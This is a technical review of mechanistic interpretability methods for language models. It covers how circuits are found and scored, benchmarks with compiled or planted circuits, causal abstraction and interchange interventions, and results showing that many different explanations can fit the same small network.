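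They also found that a circuit can look better than it is when everything a selected component sends out is kept, even along edges that the search rejected. Many studies do this. For the edges common to all five sets in the largest model, it raised accuracy by 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges. A researcher who scores circuits this way could easily miss that two of them differ, because the extra edges supply what each circuit lacks.

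### Two measures of sameness

Mahale treats *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* as the strongest objection to his study and answers it with a measurement. He recorded which prompts each circuit got right and compared the circuits in pairs. They agreed on 60.3% of prompts. Some of that agreement is accidental, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two circuits made mistakes independently. Two circuits that each get 90% of prompts right would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them by chance, so an observed agreement of 82% gives a kappa of 0. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, and he concludes that they aren't interchangeable.

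That conclusion needs qualifying because many of the circuits in the grid hardly do the task, so their disagreement is weak evidence about whether good circuits are interchangeable. Average accuracy ranged from 51% at the small end, about what guessing between two names would give, to 95% at the large end. By contrast, nearly all of the circuits from Makou and colleagues kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on their own prompts.

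But kappa stayed below 0.05 even among the large, accurate circuits, so those too made mostly unrelated mistakes. The Pythia results don't contradict this. For the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. Their accuracies were between 88% and 96%, and circuits that accurate would agree on roughly 79% to 92% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. This agreement is therefore no evidence that the circuits fail on the same examples.

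Another test in Pythia copied the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the answer to the first prompt at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. Copying worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer. The result shows that the model stores answers in the same form for rare and common words, but not that it computes them in the same way.

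The two studies also vary different things. Makou and colleagues mostly kept the search method fixed and changed the words. When they switched from ACDC to EAP-IG at the same circuit size, accuracy in the four larger models fell from around 90% to between 2% and 15%. So changing the method can produce a much less accurate circuit, which is closer to what Mahale found. The results are compatible if circuits from one good method are interchangeable where the model succeeds, while circuits from different methods may not be, and if even the good circuits make their own mistakes. Running the transfer tests used in Pythia on Mahale's more accurate circuits would settle more of this.

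### Errors that circuits leave out

If two accurate circuits fail on different prompts, at least one of them doesn't reproduce the model's errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how often circuits made the same choice as GPT-2 small, which chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. They measured this separately for the prompts the model got right and those it got wrong. They tested the original 26 heads and circuits from ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, which learns a mask for each edge.

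| Circuit | Mean ablation: model right | Mean ablation: model wrong | Resample ablation: model right | Resample ablation: model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

Under mean ablation, all four circuits usually give the right name where the model gives the wrong one. They therefore reproduce fewer than half of the model's errors, which is worse than choosing between the two names at random.

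An average hides this almost completely. Combined in their natural proportions, the two mean-ablation figures for the original circuit give 98.8% agreement with the model. A rule that always gave the right name would score 99.1% without containing any part of GPT-2. So when the model nearly always gets a task right, high agreement can't show whether a circuit describes the model or only the task. The average logit difference, on which the original circuit scored 0.956 out of 1 here, has the same weakness.

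A shortage of errors in the search data does not seem to fully explain why circuits reproduce a model's correct answers more often than its errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search, average agreement on errors rose only from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2-2B got 38% of the examples used in the search wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

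Another possible explanation is that the model chose its wrong answers by narrow margins, so any small disturbance would flip them. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers chosen by equally narrow margins. This removed some of the gaps on science questions. For a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, agreement on correct answers dropped from 80.0% to 46.7% when only narrow-margin answers were counted, below its 54.9% agreement on errors. On IOI, a gap remained for every circuit.

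A search for heads missing from the original IOI circuit restored 63 combinations of head and token position. The search rewarded agreement with the full model on its errors and penalised lost agreement on its correct answers. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind gave between 17.3% and 41.3% agreement on errors. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name, until it lost as many correct answers, gave 20.4%. The restored heads therefore carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

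Some of that information concerns the object in the sentence. In the original account, S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and it makes no difference whether John gave a bone or a snack. For the 137 errors that the larger circuit had newly reproduced, Zhang and colleagues replaced what the restored heads had read at the object's position with what they would have read if the word were "snack". This brought back the right name in 107 cases. When they repeated the swap while holding the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. In many of these cases, therefore, the object word seems to interfere with the steering, so the name movers copy the wrong name.

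On this evidence, the 26 heads do belong in the circuit. Feeding the altered S-inhibition signal into the original circuit's name movers reproduced 120 of the 137 errors, so the model's successes and many of its failures involve the same parts. The original circuit lacks some of the input that makes those parts fail. The case study covers only one circuit and doesn't explain why particular objects cause errors.

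### Prompts from outside the original set

Researchers often discard the examples a model gets wrong before they look for a circuit. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did so in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, a study of how models distinguish people from things. In one pair of sentences, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person and "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for something like a storm. For each sentence, they compared the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people with the average for a similar number of other nouns. GPT-2 small and three models of 3 to 4 billion weights favored the correct group in both sentences for only 45% to 50% of pairs, and the search for circuits used just those pairs.

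The resulting circuits are good by the usual standards. They reach at least 85% faithfulness with 1.7% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7% to 13% in the other models. Random circuits of the same size do far worse, and ablating just the 20 top-ranked edges removes over 90% of the effect.

Punzo and colleagues then ran the same circuits on three variants of the task. In the first, the sentence openings, such as "Amanda was respected by some", came from BLiMP, a published set of test sentences. The second kept the original openings but used the names of particular people and things as the possible answers. The third changed both. The table gives the full model's accuracy first and the circuit's second.

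| Model | New openings | New answers | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 85% / 95% | 100% / 69% | 86% / 5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 92% / 70% | 100% / 83% | 84% / 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89% / 91% | 100% / 89% | 94% / 17% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 84% / 33% | 100% / 79% | 94% / 52% |

The full models handle all three variants, so the failures come from the circuits. When Punzo and colleagues searched again using the new answers, they found circuits that were 92% to 96% accurate on them and overlapped with the originals by about 0.4 to 0.7. The first circuits had evidently captured part of what the models do but missed another part that the original prompts didn't require.

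The faithfulness scores did not reflect the collapse in accuracy. For each model, the paper lists the same score, between 0.86 and 0.92, on the first and third variants, even though the accuracy of GPT-2 small's circuit drops from 95% to 5%. Because the scores match to two decimals, the measure may not have responded to the new answers at all.

Even the successes on the first variant are open to doubt. In the BLiMP example, the right continuation is a person whatever the verb. If that holds throughout the set, a circuit that always favoured people would score well without using the verb, which might explain how GPT-2 small's circuit beat the full model. A constant preference for the names of things would also explain the 5%. Testing the circuit on sentences that open like BLiMP's but call for a thing would show whether it distinguishes the two cases or always favours one.

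## Tests on networks whose circuits are known

Nobody knows GPT-2 small's real circuit, so researchers can't use it to settle these disagreements. They have often scored search methods against circuits that other people traced by hand. But the hand-traced IOI circuit leaves out heads that help cause the model's errors, so a method that finds a different circuit may be closer to the real one.

To test a search method against a known answer, researchers can decide which components should do what, build a network that works that way, and run the method on it as though they didn't know the circuit.

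Most search methods give every edge an importance score, so they can be tested by checking whether the true edges score higher than the rest. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen edge from outside it. For example, if two true edges score 0.9 and 0.2 and two edges outside the circuit score 0.5 and 0.1, the true edge scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores should give about 0.5.

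### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The program is written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to things a transformer can do. An operation on each token separately becomes an MLP layer, and one that selects some tokens and averages over them becomes an attention head.

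Their main example computes what share of the characters so far are x's:

1. Mark each character 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise.
2. At each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

For the input "xacx", the program outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiler turns the program into a graph, works out which values each variable can take, builds an MLP or attention block for each step and assigns the blocks to layers. It gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream. The finished model has a 14-dimensional residual stream and needs only one working MLP layer and one working attention head. Miller and colleagues recovered this compiled circuit perfectly.

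A method might recover a compiled model's circuit perfectly only because the network is so tidy. Most of the model's weights are zero, no two variables share a dimension, and there is no LayerNorm to rescale the residual stream after an ablation. Lindner and colleagues therefore describe such tests as a "minimum bar". They add that a method that works on ordinary networks might fail on compiled ones because it depends on some property that compiled ones lack.

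*Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability* describes an attempt to make compiled models more realistic by compressing them. A single trained matrix squeezed the residual stream into fewer dimensions, while all the other weights stayed frozen. The training penalised differences from the compiled model in the final output and in every layer's output. The x-counting model worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14.

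A compressed model that sorts numbers was nearly perfect too, but the outputs of its layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled model (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). The compiled model stores each number's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed model seems to store it as a single quantity. So even training that rewards agreement at every layer can produce a network that gets the same answers with a different internal encoding. The compiler's labels then no longer describe exactly what the network does.

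### Planting a circuit during training

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) answered the objection about unrealistic weights by using each compiled model only as a specification for a new transformer, which they trained by gradient descent. The new transformer usually had more attention heads than the program needs. They assigned each head in the compiled model to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one and left the rest unassigned.

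Their training method extends an earlier one called interchange intervention training. At each step, the researchers take two inputs and one component of the compiled model. They copy that component's value from the run on one input into the run on the other, make the matching swap in the new network, and penalise any difference between the two models' outputs. The new network learns to give the right answers and to respond to interventions as the compiled model does.

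The earlier method never intervenes on the spare components, which can therefore end up affecting the output. Here is an invented example. The specification is $3x + 2$, and the network computes

$$y = A + B - C, \qquad A = 3x + 2,\quad B = x,\quad C = x$$

Only $A$ belongs to the planned circuit. At $x = 1$ the output is 5. Copying in $A$'s value from a run with $x = 5$ gives 17, as the specification predicts, because $B$ and $C$ still cancel. Copying in only $B$'s value from that run gives 9, but the specification predicts 5. An ablation study would correctly find that $B$ matters, and a benchmark would count that finding as a mistake.

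Gupta and colleagues added a training penalty that applies whenever swapping a component outside the circuit changes the output, and called the method strict interchange intervention training. They trained their 16 main networks until every tested swap on the validation data gave the right output, both for components in the circuit and for those outside it.

The weights of the resulting networks look much more like those of ordinary trained networks. In the x-counting network, one MLP matrix has nearly the same weight distribution as in a transformer trained on the task without a planted circuit. Similar weights are only weak evidence of realism, so the researchers also ran ACDC on compiled, planted and ordinarily trained networks for 11 tasks and ablated everything it left out of the circuit. The planted networks' accuracy followed that of the ordinary ones more closely than the compiled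 networks' accuracy did.

Even when the circuit is planted, which components appear to matter depends on the kind of ablation. Replacing the activations of components outside the circuit with values from other inputs, or with averages, has almost no effect. Setting them to zero does have an effect, because the training allows these components to add a constant that the rest of the network needs. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, though the effect may also reflect the known problems with zero ablation.

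Of the 86 networks in the full collection, 85 come from compiled programs. The other contains a simplified IOI circuit with three steps, which detect the repeated name, pass it on and raise the logits of the other names. That network has six layers with four heads each, and each step of the circuit corresponds to a whole layer, so it can't be used to test whether a method picks the right head within a layer.

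### How well the search methods do

On the 16 main networks, ACDC recovered the planted edges better than Subnetwork Probing (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen Subnetwork Probing score about 74% of the time. In earlier comparisons, which relied mainly on circuits found by hand, the two methods performed about equally, so testing against known circuits changed the result. ACDC and EAP-IG did not differ significantly. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that EAP-IG is as good, but 16 networks may be too few to detect a modest difference.

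Ordinary edge attribution patching did poorly, probably because it relies on gradients and the planted networks had very small ones. The gradients may have been small because the researchers had trained the networks to perfection on every swap. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuit in such simple networks won't give faithful results in large ones. That argument fails if the method did poorly because of how they planted the circuit.

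The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced, applies more methods to larger models. Its circuit track includes GPT-2 small and three newer models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Since nobody knows their circuits, the benchmark scores each method by how closely its circuits match the full model:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

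Here $C_k$ is the circuit the method builds from a share $k$ of the model's edges, and $f$ is faithfulness, rescaled so that the full model scores 1 and the fully ablated model scores 0. A CMD of 0 is best. The benchmark also reports AUROC for one network with a planted IOI circuit. The table compares the two kinds of score on the IOI task.

| Method | Planted circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: CMD (lower is better) |
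|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching every edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Edge attribution patching, values from a paired prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution patching, mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learned edge masks | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 |

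Some methods score very differently in the two columns. Patching every edge separately gives the best result on GPT-2 small and the worst on the planted circuit. Its AUROC of 0.28 there is lower than random scores should get, and reversing the ranking would give 0.72. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples for this slow method. But too few examples would normally push a ranking towards chance, not below it, so this seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

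The choice of replacement values matters too. With mean values, edge attribution patching scores about ten times worse on GPT-2 small than with values from a paired prompt, yet it does slightly better on the planted circuit. The benchmark uses paired prompts to score circuits, and Mueller and colleagues expected this to favour methods that also use them to find circuits. The comparison shows that a method's faithfulness score is a poor substitute for testing whether it recovers a known circuit. It can't show which score is the better guide to real circuits, because the two columns come from different networks, and the AUROC column from only one.

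Another weakness of CMD is that it gives little weight to small circuits. Because $k$ runs evenly from 0 to 1, circuits with less than 1% of the edges account for only a hundredth of the range. A method could do badly on the small circuits that people can study and still score close to 0.

Even the best AUROC, 0.81, would leave a researcher with many false leads. In a network with 1,000 edges, 10 of them in the true circuit, a true edge would on average rank below about 188 of the 990 other edges.

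*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes other teams' attempts to beat these results. Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track. One combined the scores of several existing methods, and another discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data. Some faithfulness scores improved, but the results include no scores for the new methods on the planted circuit.

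The benchmark's other track, which has no answer key, tests methods for finding where a model stores a variable that researchers have proposed, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. If the proposal is right, copying in the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best method for this variable produced the predicted answer 65% of the time in its best layer. Results in Gemma-2 2B were at chance. Mueller and colleagues point out that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that the tested methods can't detect. Researchers could tell these two cases apart in a model with a planted carry variable.

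### Networks trained to be readable

Gao and colleagues looked for circuits that their sparse models of Python code had learned, rather than planting any. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so a researcher can hope to read a circuit directly from the weights.

For each of 20 simple tasks, they learned a mask that removes as many parts of the model as possible while keeping the loss on the task below a target. The parts are as small as single neurons and single channels of an attention head, and mean ablation replaces each removed part's activation with its average. At equal loss on the training text, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

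They traced one circuit in full. It decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quote, and it has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. The first MLP layer turns the opening quote into two signals. One is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening quote.
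3. The head copies the second signal to the last token, which raises the logit of the matching quote.

The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The same components may do other things on other text through the remaining 32.

A second circuit, for closing nested lists, led to a testable prediction. The model seems to estimate nesting depth by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the tokens so far. If so, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list as if it were not nested. The complete model failed this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a high faithfulness score, because the circuit predicted errors on inputs that were not used to find it.

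For manual interpretation, the researchers chose circuits that looked simple, and they spent about a day on each. They state that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that, among other things, replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with any of the values they take on ordinary text. In early experiments, that requirement alone was much harder to meet than mean ablation, which can hide a dependence that varied replacements would expose.

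### From sparse networks to dense ones

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so developers are unlikely to replace dense models with them. To learn about a dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. The training objective favors matching the dense model's output even when a run starts in one model and finishes in the other.

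The researchers then changed the quote-type signal in a sparse model and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both results suggest that the dense model has directions with roughly the proposed meanings and that later layers use them.

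They don't show that the dense model computes the signal in the same way. As with the compressed sorting model, a stand-in can match the outputs by other means. Suppose every variable called `items` in the test code is a list. The dense model might look up how the code defined the variable while its sparse partner reads only the name, and the two would agree on every test. Only a prompt in which `items` is a string, or an intervention on the definition, would reveal the difference.

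Sheng and Fu found little overlap between the connections of dense and sparse networks, which is another reason for caution. In a sparse network, they could still check a circuit against the known structure of the task. They ablated the components that were in the circuits for compound proofs but not in those for simple proofs. Accuracy fell on compound proofs but stayed mostly intact on the corresponding simple ones.

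### Why a planted circuit is easier to find

Recovering a planted circuit shows that a method can find a mechanism that really exists, at least in a small network with one task. This rules out many basic errors that high faithfulness on GPT-2 small can't rule out. But networks with planted circuits lack some of the difficulties that make natural networks hard to analyse.

One of these problems is self-repair. Strict training requires the output to change exactly as the specification predicts whenever researchers swap a circuit component. A backup head that offset part of the change would increase the loss, so training tends to eliminate it. Compiled models have a similar advantage, since most of them show essentially no interaction between components. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, self-repair and interaction between components both affect the heads that researchers most want to understand.

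A network with a planted circuit also has one intended answer, whereas ACDC found many different circuits in Pythia that worked about equally well. Researchers can't use recovery scores to choose among those circuits or to determine whether there is a single right answer. Gupta and colleagues propose networks that each contain many circuits, which would at least remove the assumption that a network does only one thing. Researchers could go further and plant two redundant routes to the same output, then check whether a method finds both.

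## From a circuit to a named algorithm

A search method that recovers exactly the right circuit shows which components produce the behaviour and how they connect, but the researcher still has to work out what they compute. A faithfulness score can't determine this, because it measures only how closely outputs match, and different algorithms can give the same output on every input.

For three bits $a$, $b$ and $c$, the formulas (a AND b) OR c and (a OR c) AND (b OR c) agree on all eight inputs, but only the first uses a AND b as an intermediate value. A network that gets all eight inputs right could be using either formula, or neither. Because the formulas differ only in their intermediate values, a test of which one, if either, the network uses has to intervene on those values.

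### Swapping an intermediate value

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain such a test with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds $x$ and $y$, stores the sum at some location $L$, and then adds $z$. The researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and copies the activations at $L$ into a run on (1, 2, 3). If $L$ carries $x + y$, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

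This is an interchange intervention, an activation patch for which a proposed algorithm predicts the exact output. The copied value comes from the network's run on one input, called the source, and goes into its run on another, called the base.

For the three-bit task, suppose one hypothesis is that $L$ carries a AND b, and a rival hypothesis is that $L$ carries a OR c. Some swaps can separate them and some can't:

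| Base (a, b, c) | Source (a, b, c) | Predicted output if $L$ carries a AND b | Predicted output if $L$ carries a OR c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, for example, a AND b is 1 in the source and c is 0 in the base, so the first hypothesis predicts 1 OR 0 = 1. The rival hypothesis predicts 1 AND 0 = 0, because a OR c is 1 in the source and b OR c is 0 in the base.

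Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network does what the algorithm predicts:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,\,s}\mathbb{1}\big[A_{V\leftarrow s}(b) = N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

Here $b$ and $s$ run over the $n$ possible bases and sources. $A_{V\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output on the base when its variable $V$ has the value it takes on the source, and $N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on the base when the activations at $L$ come from the source. Each term in the sum is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

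A hypothesis about a location can get a high IIA even if that location does nothing. Three bits give 64 pairs of inputs. If $L$ does nothing in a network that gets the task right, no swap changes the output, but the hypothesis that $L$ carries a AND b still scores 52 out of 64, or 81%, because the algorithm also predicts no change for those 52 pairs. A location that really carries a OR c, in a network using the rival formula, scores only 44 out of 64 on the same hypothesis. Any IIA below 100% therefore needs to be compared with a baseline.

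An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when the agreement is complete. In Geiger and colleagues' version, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, and every intervention on a variable has a matching intervention on the neurons with the same effect. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) requires agreement for all bases and sources, though on most real tasks researchers can only test a sample. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the idea as a theoretical foundation for all of mechanistic interpretability and also covers activation patching, path patching and causal scrubbing.

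Passing the interchange intervention test is stronger evidence than a successful probe. A probe is a small model trained to read a variable from a network's activations, and it can succeed by using information that the network never uses. The intervention succeeds only if changing the activations at $L$ changes the output in the right way. The activations at $L$ may also correlate with $z$, but if the test passes on every pair, the network isn't using $L$ as a source of $z$.

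Geiger and colleagues tried the method on two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of "every", "no" and "not". A classifier built on the transformer BERT got 88% right, and a recurrent network got 46%. Using interchange interventions, they found that the BERT model partly followed a step-by-step logical procedure, though this doesn't explain what it does the rest of the time. They found no such structure in the recurrent network.

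Researchers also have to think of the right algorithm and guess where its variables are. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong guesses can miss the real structure.

### Resampling what should not matter

Causal scrubbing checks that the output stays the same when the hypothesis predicts no change, whereas an interchange intervention checks for a predicted change. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues developed causal scrubbing in 2022 at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and described it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. A hypothesis about a network implies that many activations could be different without affecting the behaviour. The researcher replaces them all with activations from other inputs and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

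Suppose again that $L$ carries a AND b and nothing else. On the input (0, 1, 0), a AND b is 0, so we can replace the activations at $L$ with those from any other input on which it is 0, such as (0, 0, 1). If the hypothesis is right, the output stays at 0. But if the network uses the rival formula and $L$ carries a OR c, the activations from (0, 0, 1) change both the value at $L$ and the output from 0 to 1. Components that the hypothesis leaves out can receive activations from any input.

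Causal scrubbing tests the interpretation as well as the choice of components, because two researchers who agree on the circuit but disagree about $L$ would allow different replacements. Redwood Research used it to refine explanations of how a small language model continues repeated sequences and how another small model checks whether parentheses balance.

But a vague hypothesis can pass too easily. If the researcher claims that $L$ carries the whole input, the only permitted replacement is the activation already there, so nothing changes and the hypothesis passes. The claim that $L$ carries a AND b also passes when $L$ does nothing. Interchange interventions would expose the second mistake, because the output would fail to change on 12 of the 64 pairs.

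### One small network, thousands of explanations

A researcher can find a circuit and then interpret it, or propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether either route leads to a single answer. They trained a multi-layer perceptron on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list the candidate explanations and test each one.

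| What they listed | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Every circuit in the network | Remove everything else and see whether the circuit still computes XOR | 85 circuits with perfect accuracy |
| Every way to label a circuit's neurons as logic gates | Check that the labels fit the neurons' activations on XOR inputs | 535.8 readings per circuit on average, 45,543 in total |
| Every set of neurons that might carry the intermediate values of two candidate algorithms | Interchange interventions | 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm |

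One neuron can be labelled as several logic gates. Méloux and colleagues describe an example in a second XOR network of the same size. One of its hidden neurons has its lowest activation when both inputs are 1, a middle value when only one is, and its highest when neither is. A logic gate has only two values, so the researcher must choose a threshold to divide the three levels. The neuron perfectly matches a NAND gate (0 only when both inputs are 1) if the threshold is −0.003, and a NOR gate (1 only when both inputs are 0) if it is 0.321.

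Other differences between readings matter less. The paper lists 24 readings for one circuit in this second network, but judging by the dividing lines, there are only six different ways of turning its activations into zeros and ones. The readings otherwise differ only on combinations of values that never occur. For example, a later neuron receives the NAND and the NOR of the inputs, and can be read as either copying the NAND value or computing the OR of the two. Those labels differ only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which no input produces. An interchange intervention could produce that combination by taking the two values from different inputs.

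Interchange interventions do seem to narrow down the possible algorithms here. Of the 56 XOR formulas that Méloux and colleagues tried on this second network, four had perfect alignments, for a total of 12 alignments. The three-level neuron is a NAND gate in half of the 24 readings but in none of the 12 alignments. The four formulas are also similar enough that many people would call them the same algorithm. Each combines "A AND B" with "A OR B", and two of them repeat a step. They form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair are rewritten versions of each other, since NOT (p OR q) is the same as (NOT p) AND (NOT q).

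The main uncertainty left in that network is where the OR value is, because either of two neurons could carry it. Méloux and colleagues count this as a conflict too, since a mechanistic explanation is supposed to give the location as well as the algorithm. Their totals are a fair count of the explanations that the usual criteria accept, but those explanations describe fewer different ways of computing XOR than the totals suggest.

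### How the counts change with size and training

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks and several logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. The medians exclude networks in which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

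Learning several tasks had the opposite effect. Networks with three neurons per hidden layer learned between one and six gates at once. The number of explanations per gate fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no clear change. A network that learns more tasks has less spare capacity, which probably leaves fewer alternative ways to compute each one. Large language models are very wide and also learn many tasks, so we can't use these two trends to predict how many explanations we would find in them.

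The counts are lower bounds for several reasons. The search for readings assigned each gate to a single neuron, although a network could spread a gate over several. In the larger study, the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components, because there were too many bigger ones. Bigger circuits also have far more possible readings, so including them would add a great deal to the total. The algorithms were all built from logic gates, which excludes other kinds of explanation.

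Incomplete training doesn't explain the ambiguity. Training to a much lower loss modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of places where each one fitted. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000, perhaps because the remaining circuits were larger.

Méloux and colleagues also tried a less artificial task, training a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The network ended in a chain of small layers, which alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced the chain's part of the computation. Each of these could complete any valid circuit in the rest of the network, so the whole network has either no valid circuit of this kind or at least 3,209. The ambiguity can therefore persist in a larger network trained on real images, though the small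 final layers made it possible to find.

### When the map does the computing

Méloux and colleagues matched each variable to whole neurons. A network might instead spread a variable across many neurons, so researchers often search for it in another coordinate system. They use an alignment map $\phi$, which turns a layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates and can be reversed. An interchange intervention then takes three steps:

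1. Apply $\phi$ to the activations from the base and from the source.
2. Replace the base's coordinates for the variable with the source's.
3. Apply $\phi^{-1}$ to turn the result back into activations, and let the later layers continue from there.

In distributed alignment search, $\phi$ is linear, essentially a rotation, and gradient descent adjusts it until the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, removed that restriction and proved that the test then becomes empty. Any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it, given five assumptions:

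1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of all texts and all digital images.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would make the network produce it.
4. The network is wide and deep enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
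5. The network gets the task right.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption if one ignores rounding. The third assumption can fail because a language model may be unable to produce some words in its vocabulary, but earlier researchers found that this seldom happens.

The proof builds a suitable map. In the three-bit task, for example, suppose the eight inputs are numbered 1 to 8. Each input produces different activations, so the map can send the activations for input 5 to the coordinates (5, 5), those for input 7 to (7, 7), and so on. The first coordinate stands for the variable a AND b. Because this coordinate identifies the whole input, it also determines the value of a AND b.

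Swapping the first coordinate from input 7 into the run on input 1 gives (7, 1). No ordinary input produces this pair, so the map can translate it back into any unused activations. By the third assumption, some activations make the network give whatever output the algorithm predicts for this swap, and the map uses those. Once the map has suitable activations for all 56 mixed pairs like this one, the IIA is 100%.

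The same trick works for the rival formula. With base (0, 0, 0) and source (1, 1, 0), the first formula predicts 1 and the rival predicts 0. Each formula's map translates the mixed pair into activations that lead to the output that formula predicts. The network is the same in both cases, so the difference between the algorithms is entirely in the map, which is a lookup table of the answers the researcher wanted.

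A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean that training will find one, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps made of small reversible networks. One experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights and a short version of the IOI algorithm. Its single variable records whether the names follow the pattern "Mary and John … Mary" or "Mary and John … John". Only the two largest models learned the task, but the maps gave perfect alignment for models of every size with random weights. In the largest model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect alignment throughout training, although the model only began to do the task at around step 3,000.

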